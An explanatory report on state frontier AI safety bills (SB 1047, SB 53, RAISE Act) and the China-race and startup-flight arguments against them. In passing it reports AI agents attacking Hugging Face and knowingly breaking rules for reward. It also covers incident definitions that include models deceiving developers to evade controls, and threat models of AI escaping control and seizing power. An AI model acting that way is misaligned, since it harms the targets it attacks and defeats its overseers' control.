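# China-competition and innovation arguments against state frontier AI safety bills

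## The bills and the arguments on each side

Between 2024 and 2026 the legislatures of California and New York passed three bills meant to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, described it in *California's SB 53* as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a rewritten version in March 2026.

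Opponents mostly objected to the bills' expected side effects rather than their goal. They argued that state rules would hand the lead in AI to China, drive startups out of the state, or leave companies facing fifty conflicting laws. In 2025 they asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all.

### Which models the bills cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train it by running large amounts of data through a network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Capability is hard to write into a statute because nobody can measure it before the model exists. Companies want to know whether a law will apply before they pay for training, and regulators want a test that outsiders can check, so legislators use stand-ins for capability.

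The main criterion is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. All three bills set it at 10^26 operations, or steps of arithmetic. SB 1047 also regulated large computing clusters, the smallest of which had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the maximum.

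As chips get cheaper, smaller firms can afford training runs that once only the largest companies could, so a fixed compute threshold alone would eventually cover them too. SB 1047 therefore added a cost test, under which the computation also had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. *SB 1047* (2024), the June analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stressed that only new legislation could change the dollar figure, though a state body could change the compute threshold starting in 2027.

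SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use a company's revenue, rather than a model's cost, to decide who has most of the duties. These fall on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A richly funded startup with few customers could therefore train an extremely powerful model and face only the lighter duties. California's legislators recognized this gap, finding in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that another law may be needed.

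Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes another concern among critics, a "regulatory cliff" where companies stay just under the compute threshold or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue makes that second threshold harder to avoid. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

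### What the final texts required

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom; the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed a year later; and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that replaced the first RAISE text.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
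|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed August 2024, vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026, in force from January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute; also fine-tuned versions of such models, at 3 × 10^25 operations or more and over $10 million | Over 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning | Same as SB 53, if developed, deployed or operating in New York |
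| Who owes the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks or crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, testing, reasonable care; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a detailed safety framework; publish a report with each new model; file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs |
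| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None required | None required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum civil penalty for developers | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |

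The bills differ most in the kind of duty they impose. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer must write and publish its own safety framework and is accountable to the state for following it.

The bills' penalties also differ in kind. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation rose with the model's cost, from $10 million at the $100 million threshold to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. It applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 also penalizes paperwork failures and broken promises, with a cap equal to 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it can fine. Its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller developers have reporting duties but face no fine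 under it.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also define incidents differently from SB 1047. SB 1047 covered events, such as the theft of model weights, that only raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a "critical safety incident" is any of the following: tampering with or theft of weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, an AI-run break-in that hurts nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage is reportable only if the model deceived its developer in that way.

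### The case for the bills

The bills' sponsors argue that the state should act now because AI could cause, or help someone cause, mass deaths or enormous damage. When SB 1047 cleared the legislature, its author's press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, named cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; chemical, nuclear or biological weapons; and "automated crime". In the same release, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, asked for "legislation with real teeth". SB 53's findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

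These dangers can arise in two ways. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which a model gives malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction. In the second, an AI system evades its creators' control and gathers resources and power on its own. Wiener's release focused on misuse. The Assembly committee's staff were blunter about loss of control, opening their 2024 analysis with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies who warned that it could lead to human extinction.

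All three bills exclude harm from information that people could readily get elsewhere, such as the contents of a published chemistry textbook that a chatbot repeats. They also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model added nothing material.

Supporters added that the duties would cost companies little, because the largest had already promised to do most of this voluntarily. A law that writes down existing practice may also change little, but according to SB 53's findings, not all developers report consistently or in enough detail, and voluntary promises leave the government without timely information. The supporters' case was weaker on timing in 2024. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that SB 1047 dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which let opponents treat the harms as speculation and the costs as real.

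### The case against them

Some opponents of the bills argue that the United States is racing China for the lead in AI, and that regulating American developers slows only the United States. They consider even a well-drafted safety law dangerous because they believe losing the lead would be worse than the accidents the law might prevent.

The innovation argument is that the bills would hurt startups, investment, the state's economy and open-source work, where developers publish models for others to download and modify. The most concrete version is the relocation argument, that companies and engineers will leave a state that regulates.

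Much of the opposition came from trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047. By September 2025, the associations' opposition had softened somewhat. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took the position "oppose unless amended". Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported SB 53.

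Opponents also make the patchwork argument, which says that differing state laws burden developers so much that only federal rules should apply. This would require preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. A president has much less power to displace state laws. Zhang and colleagues note that state AI laws generally cannot be preempted without an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order aimed at them.

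Preemption can come with or without federal rules. The proposed 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years without replacing those laws with a federal safety regime. Several 2026 federal drafts paired preemption with national duties. A federal compliance pathway is milder than either because the state law stays in force. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this path and then fails to meet the federal standard has broken state law.

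### Timeline

Dates of introduction and passage come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) for the California bills, and from BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) for the first version of New York's bill.

- February 7, 2024: Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047. The state Senate passes it 32–1 on May 21.
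- August 28–29, 2024: The Assembly passes an amended SB 1047, and the Senate gives final approval, 29–9.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes it, with concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).
- January 7, 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- March 27, 2025: New York legislators introduce the RAISE Act, which passes on June 12.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill.
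- September 13, 2025: The California Senate gives SB 53 final approval, 29–8 by the roll call in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signs it on September 29.
- December 2025: President Trump issues an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul signs the RAISE Act on December 19.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act, by the chronology in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
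- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and colleagues propose the FRONTIER Act, with national rules on audits and incident reports. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises both protection from catastrophic risk and continued American leadership.
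- September 2026: Senate negotiators want federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Mid-November 2026: California's attorney general announces a suit against OpenAI in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It concerns a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law, not SB 53.

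### What counts as a concession

Here, a concession is a change that weakens or narrows a bill and that a document links to an objection. A bill can be weakened or narrowed after an argument is made without the argument being the cause. Crediting a concession to a particular argument therefore requires evidence of who asked for the change, what reason they gave, when the text changed, and what else could explain it.

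In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), dated September 11, committee staff listed more than a dozen ways the bill had narrowed since the committee first approved it, and wrote that the purpose was "to address opposition concerns". One change raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The timing is consistent with a response to opponents, but staff linked the changes to opponents as a group and did not tie the higher threshold to any one opponent or reason. The best evidence of the reason is in the law's findings, which include the phrase "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

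However, Wiener may have been bargaining with Governor Newsom as much as with the trade associations. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, had convened the working group whose report SB 53 set out to implement, and would decide whether SB 53 became law. The higher revenue threshold was a concession to the opposition, and probably to the innovation argument, but it is unclear how much it was also meant to satisfy Newsom.

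It is harder to tell who influenced New York's law because of the chapter amendment, a practice in which the governor signs a bill on the legislature's promise to amend it afterwards. The public can see the text before and after, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* shows how much of it came from California's law, but who asked for which changes is largely private. There is even less public evidence of influence from the argument about a race with China. Nothing in the California staff's list of changes to SB 53 mentions China.

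## The argument that state rules would hand the AI lead to China

During the 2024 fight over SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. This argument depends on four claims and fails if any one of them is false.

1. The United States and China are racing for the lead in AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Representative Gary Palmer, a Republican, at a House hearing that year: "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence."
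2. State rules slow American developers. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead."
3. Chinese developers do not carry the same burden. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."
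4. Losing the lead would cost more than the accidents the rules might prevent. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance."

Sacks was referring to a federal order, and Andreessen was writing about AI safety regulation in general. Opponents of the state bills applied the same reasoning to California and New York.

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it. The durable lead assumption is that moving faster now creates a lead that rivals cannot soon close. The "low drag" assumption, despite its name, is that rules slow developers enough that removing them would speed up development significantly. The net strategic benefit assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment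 takes away. Abiri does not dispute that the countries compete, but he argues that deregulation fails even as a national security policy, because each country loosens its rules for fear of the other and both end up vulnerable.

### From the Senate hearings to the state bills

American officials began to worry about an AI race in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon used this worry to argue against restrictions. In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind its Chinese competitors.

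The same thinking shaped Congress's early discussions of how to govern chatbots. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach found recurring beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its spread is inevitable, and that American companies are building a technology that carries the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last belief "AI nationalism".

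William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked senators to balance national security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area." Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy. Neither remark is an argument against safety rules.

One witness, Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia, even used China as an example of too much regulation, cautioning senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place." Within about a year, Sacks was treating China as a country that would never hamper its own companies. Leach points out a similar tension in the industry's testimony, which presented AI as both unstoppable and too fragile to survive strict rules. The study groups statements by theme and gives examples of each, so it shows that the race framing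 was present in these hearings, but not how much of the testimony it took up or whether it changed any senator's mind.

By March 2025, companies were using the argument against state rules. OpenAI, which had written to oppose SB 1047 in 2024, told the White House that state rules could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security. Google asked for "federal pre-emption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models." Senator Ted Cruz made the same case in Congress that spring. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI also used the race to oppose restrictions on copyrighted training material.

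### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China is not racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that its leaders have not made it a national target. The government aims to spread AI through the economy and reduce the country's dependence on low-cost exports. In their view, American companies are racing each other to AGI, and they cite the threat of Chinese AGI when they ask for energy projects, copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

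China's later plans mostly fit this account. Its AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and the five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence." The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. The Transformer article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, so it is not an independent check on his view, but the plans are public.

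The article also retells a *New Yorker* report on the origin of one version of the race story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in federal money by warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a company can race without orders from its government. President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. A secret program would also not appear in a published plan. Abiri notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and revisions to its rules.

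The United States and China are ordinary rivals in AI, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say, but there is much less evidence that they are racing to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warned that the United States might provoke it into doing so. This matters for the state bills because opponents tend to show that the rivalry exists and then assume the stakes of a race to AGI. Falling a few months behind in a commercial contest would hurt American companies but would not by itself give China global dominance.

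### How large the American lead is

Chinese companies build models close to the American frontier. Stanford's AI Index, which Abiri uses, compared scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from unnamed models. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in the index's 2026 edition.

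Other percentages vary widely. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These numbers are hard to compare, and none translates directly into time. Chatbot Arena's ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage gap without any change in the models.

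A different test showed a much larger gap at the end of the year. The independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, in twelfth place. The AI entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), cautions that the tester had changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi suspects that the new tests exposed a gap the old ones had hidden. That is plausible, since developers can tune models to familiar tests, but scores from different tests cannot show that the gap grew.

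Measurements in months are more useful for judging a law that might cause delay. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That estimate covers models through December 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the lag could reach nine months in late 2026. Epoch AI has also published a four-month figure for 2026, but that figure compares models whose weights anyone can download with models that companies keep closed, regardless of country. Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the American lead, with four and nine as low and high cases.

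Abiri argues that the narrow gap shows that leads in AI do not last. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and in 2024 attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion, yet Chinese models kept catching up. Abiri attributes this to developers publishing many models openly, researchers changing jobs and countries, and costs falling fast. The price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold in about two years. DeepSeek reportedly trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for $6 million, although Abiri grants that the full development cost was probably much higher.

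Epoch AI's record complicates this conclusion. Each American model's advantage lasted months, but American developers as a group stayed ahead for about three years by repeatedly releasing new ones. The small gap that makes Abiri doubt the value of the lead also makes opponents of regulation more anxious about delay, because a short lead is easy to lose.

### How much delay would use up the lead

Abiri's evidence that good rules cause little delay comes mostly from other fields. Britain's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision and cut the time to authorization by 40%. The median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. IBM reported that common standards for tracking the origin of data cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%.

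These examples show that regulators and companies can design a process well or badly, but not that a new legal duty adds no burden. The drug figures compare slow regulation with faster regulation, and IBM was describing its own internal program. Abiri also gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank banking law, which raised costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. None of these examples measures the delay a state AI safety law would cause, and the opponents' slogans don't include an estimate of it.

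Suppose a state requires developers to publish safety documents with each new model, and this delays every American release by the same number of weeks. Suppose also that Chinese developers keep their current pace and face no such delay. By a rough calculation, the delay would have to be about 30 weeks to erase a seven-month American lead.

If work on the next model continues while staff finish the documents, the delays do not accumulate. Every American model reaches the public *d* weeks later, and the lead shrinks by *d* weeks in total. The duty would have to delay each release by 30 weeks to eliminate the lead.

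A harsher assumption is that the people who write the documents also build the next model, so each delay pushes back all later releases. A lead of *L* weeks is then gone after *n* releases if each delay, *d*, is *L*/*n* weeks. With a major release every three months, a developer makes eight releases in two years, so delays of a little under four weeks each (30/8) would erase a 30-week lead.

| American lead | Weeks per release if delays do not add up | Weeks per release if they add up over one year (4 releases) | Weeks per release if they add up over two years (8 releases) |
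|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 30 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 39 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

A developer that releases a new model every month would lose its lead sooner. If the delays add up, a delay of about 1.3 weeks per release would erase a seven-month lead in two years.

Publishing documents probably causes a delay closer to days than to weeks. The largest developers already publish much of this material, and their staff can write it while final tests are running. The assumption that delays fully add up is also extreme, because it implies that an entire company stops work to write a report. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 0.27 points a week. Its uncertainty range for a single model, GPT-5.2, spans about eight points, so the effect of a one-week delay would be far too small to detect on the index.

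The calculation may overstate the damage, because Chinese developers learn partly from American releases, including through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If an American release comes a week late, some of that learning starts a week late too. But a law can do more than require publication, and audits, legal uncertainty and fear of liability could each delay a release longer than writing a report would.

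The race argument does have real force against slow licensing, where a company must get approval before releasing a model. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months while Chinese regulators completed a mandatory security assessment, according to Abiri, who takes the example from Ó hÉigeartaigh. A delay that long would use up most of a seven-month lead. But none of the three state bills required a state agency to approve a model before release. SB 1047 came closest because it banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and a cautious company might have taken months to rule out such a risk.

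### The rules Chinese developers face

China began restraining its AI companies in 2023, before Sacks asked whether it would do so and answered, "Obviously not." Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since that August, cover services offered to the public. Providers must file their algorithms with the authorities, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, partly to support the industry. By March 2025, 346 services had registered, and Abiri writes that most leading models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

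Chinese developers therefore face a government check before launch that California has never imposed. But the Measures chiefly control content. Unlike SB 53, they do not require a developer to publish a plan for preventing mass casualties. China has begun to move toward broader safety rules. A 2024 Communist Party resolution proposed an "AI security oversight system", and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe government work on a general AI law. Opponents can fairly say that Chinese law does not currently impose the same duties as SB 53, but it does restrict Chinese companies.

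On paper, state laws can apply to Chinese developers. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the model it trains, with no exemption for foreign companies. The RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, which on its face would include a Chinese company's model offered to New Yorkers.

Both laws' compute threshold of 10^26 operations has probably excluded most Chinese models so far. Epoch AI's estimates for prominent Chinese models of 2025 range from 3.4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3 to a speculative 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, about a seventh of the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4. Some American models may also fall below the threshold, as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 does, and newer Chinese models may have exceeded it.

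Alibaba would not fall under the $500 million revenue threshold, since its group revenue is many times higher. A younger company such as Moonshot could fall below it while having the best model in China. Even if that company exceeded the compute threshold, it would have only SB 53's lighter duties and face no fine. California could therefore have more power over a conglomerate with a weaker model than over a startup with a stronger one. This applies equally to American startups, so the threshold favors companies with low revenue rather than Chinese companies.

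American and Chinese developers differ most in how easily a state can enforce its rules against them. To collect a fine, a state attorney general has to bring the company before a court that has authority over it and then find assets to satisfy the judgment. A Chinese company with offices or a cloud business in the United States has assets at risk. One that only posts its weights online may have none, and copies that people have downloaded will keep running whatever the court decides. An American firm that only hosts such a model does not become its developer under SB 53, because it did not train the model.

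Opponents are thus partly right that state laws burden American developers more than Chinese ones, because of the compute threshold and the difficulty of enforcing state law abroad. Both problems would remain under any state law that relies on fines, including one written with China in mind.

### What losing the lead would cost

The best defense of the race framing explains why even a lead of a few months could matter enormously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this defense the "dominance doctrine" and describes it from its proponents' own writings, without endorsing it.

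The argument begins with AI systems that can do most AI research themselves. From then on, the country with the best systems improves them fastest, so a small lead grows. The leader then uses its systems to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or missile defenses that stop a nuclear strike. Eventually it can disarm its rivals without suffering much harm itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage.

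This is a serious reply to Abiri. Chinese models caught up between 2023 and 2025, when people still did most AI research, and they may not keep catching up once AI automates that work. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Qi thinks the use of AI to improve the next generation of AI may already be part of why American companies pulled ahead in 2026. That is one entrepreneur's interpretation of one ranking, but it fits what the dominance doctrine predicts.

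The doctrine still does little to support the case against the state bills, because it concerns the systems that companies use for their own research, often before anyone outside can use them. A safety report due when a model is released delays customers' access, but the company can keep using the model internally while staff write the report. Amodei's position shows that someone can believe in the race and accept such rules. He has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and his company supported SB 53.

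The dominance doctrine also assumes that the winner will be able to control what it builds. Rendall and colleagues question this and describe three dangers of racing. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to strike first. Or the winner might lose control of systems far more capable than people, in which case neither country would have won.

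Abiri disputes the net strategic benefit assumption. If capabilities spread within months, an American company that skips safety work gains a brief advantage, but the dangerous capability soon becomes available to everyone, including adversaries. Abiri expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, help with biological weapons later, and loss of control over AGI in the long run. This argument is strongest where a rule would reduce the danger. It is uncertain how much protection a published safety framework provides or how much harm falling behind would do, so Andreessen and Abiri are both making a judgment when they rank the two risks.

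Supporters of safety rules have also used the race with China to argue their side. In his January 2025 farewell address, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI, and warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats. The California bills contain a more specific version of this idea. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against "advanced persistent threats", a term for skilled and well-funded hackers who often work for governments. SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights.

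Whoever steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023, and an intruder stole details of OpenAI's internal work the same year. If China stole the weights of the leading American model, the United States could lose up to 30 weeks of lead at once. With a 30-week lead, a security duty that delayed American developers by one week would break even if it lowered the chance of such a theft by a little over three percentage points. The true break-even point is higher, because a thief also needs enough chips to run the model and falls behind again when the next one appears. A developer can also publish a security plan without having good security, and SB 53 lets developers redact details that would help an attacker.

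An unsafe system can also damage the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A similar failure inside a power company or an army would reduce the advantage the United States had gained by building the system first.

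## The argument that startups and open-source developers would leave or stop building

Opponents of SB 1047 worried about California's economy as well as the country's lead over China. They usually made three predictions together: companies would leave the state, compliance costs would overwhelm small firms, and large developers would stop releasing the open models that small firms build on. Each could come true without the others. For example, a startup could stay in San Francisco and have no obligations under the bill, but still suffer if Meta stopped releasing its models.

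### What the opponents predicted

In June 2024 Y Combinator, a San Francisco company that funds and trains startups, organized a letter warning that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent." Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) counted more than 140 AI startup founders among the signers, while Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) put the number at more than 130. The signers believed that developers outside California would escape the bill, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California." Senator Wiener's reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), quoted that line and called it inaccurate.

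Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised similar concerns in an August letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, saw "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or keep their models out of California. Much of her letter concerned open models. She wrote that small companies have advanced models to build on only because bigger companies publish them, and that a developer liable for other people's misuse will stop publishing.

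Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024) that the bill would hurt universities and "little tech", the industry's name for startups. She wrote that no developer can predict every use of a model, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs", so the threat of liability would make them defensive. She also argued that students who learn by studying open models would lose access to them. In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's Brain research team, called the bill an attack on open source.

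Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made all three predictions in a 14-page letter to Wiener. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, so it had a financial interest in the outcome. Li did too, because Andreessen Horowitz had backed her startup. Lovely reports in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that neither Fortune, which published her article, nor the members of Congress who cited it mentioned this backing. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they do not make the arguments wrong.

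### Moving the headquarters

Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A lab could avoid the bill only by giving up customers in the world's fifth-largest economy. According to Fortune (2024), he said the prediction that companies would flee was a "tired argument". In a letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he added that the same prediction about the state's data privacy law had been wrong.

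Andreessen Horowitz had a good objection to this, which was that developers could avoid the bill by moving out of California. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, and the bill had no clause limiting it to developers that did business in California or had some other connection to the state. The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August still had no such clause.

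Selling a model to Californians is conduct inside California, so a court could plausibly apply the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models to a Texas company with Californian customers. But the duties that began before training, such as writing a safety protocol and building a way to shut the model down, would be harder to enforce against a company that trained its models in Texas.

The firm also argued that SB 1047 violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that developers in other states would be free of the bill. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which the firm's letter cites, the Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, including pigs raised in other states. The ruling shows that a state can sometimes set conditions on what out-of-state businesses sell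 there, though it does not settle how a court would treat an AI law.

SB 53 also omits location from its definitions of a developer, which depend on computing power and revenue (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Lawyers seem to read the law much as Wiener read SB 1047. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), for example, advises companies that do business in California and develop foundation models. New York's RAISE Act is clearer, because both versions expressly cover models deployed in the state. A company that offers its model to New Yorkers therefore gains little by moving its offices to another state.

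Andreessen Horowitz's examples of companies leaving California mostly involve costs that a move reduces. Hewlett Packard Enterprise moved its headquarters to Houston "to save costs, recruit talent", according to the headline of an article the firm cites. Apple, another example, announced plans in 2021 for a $1 billion campus in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in California. A company can avoid high rents and state taxes by moving, but the state's rules on what it sells would still apply if it kept its customers there.

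Some parts of an AI safety law do depend on where people work. Andreessen Horowitz cited a ruling that California labor law does not cover a nonresident's work in another state. By that reasoning, employees whom a developer moved to Texas might lose the whistleblower protections in SB 1047 and SB 53, even if the developer's duties to publish documents stayed the same.

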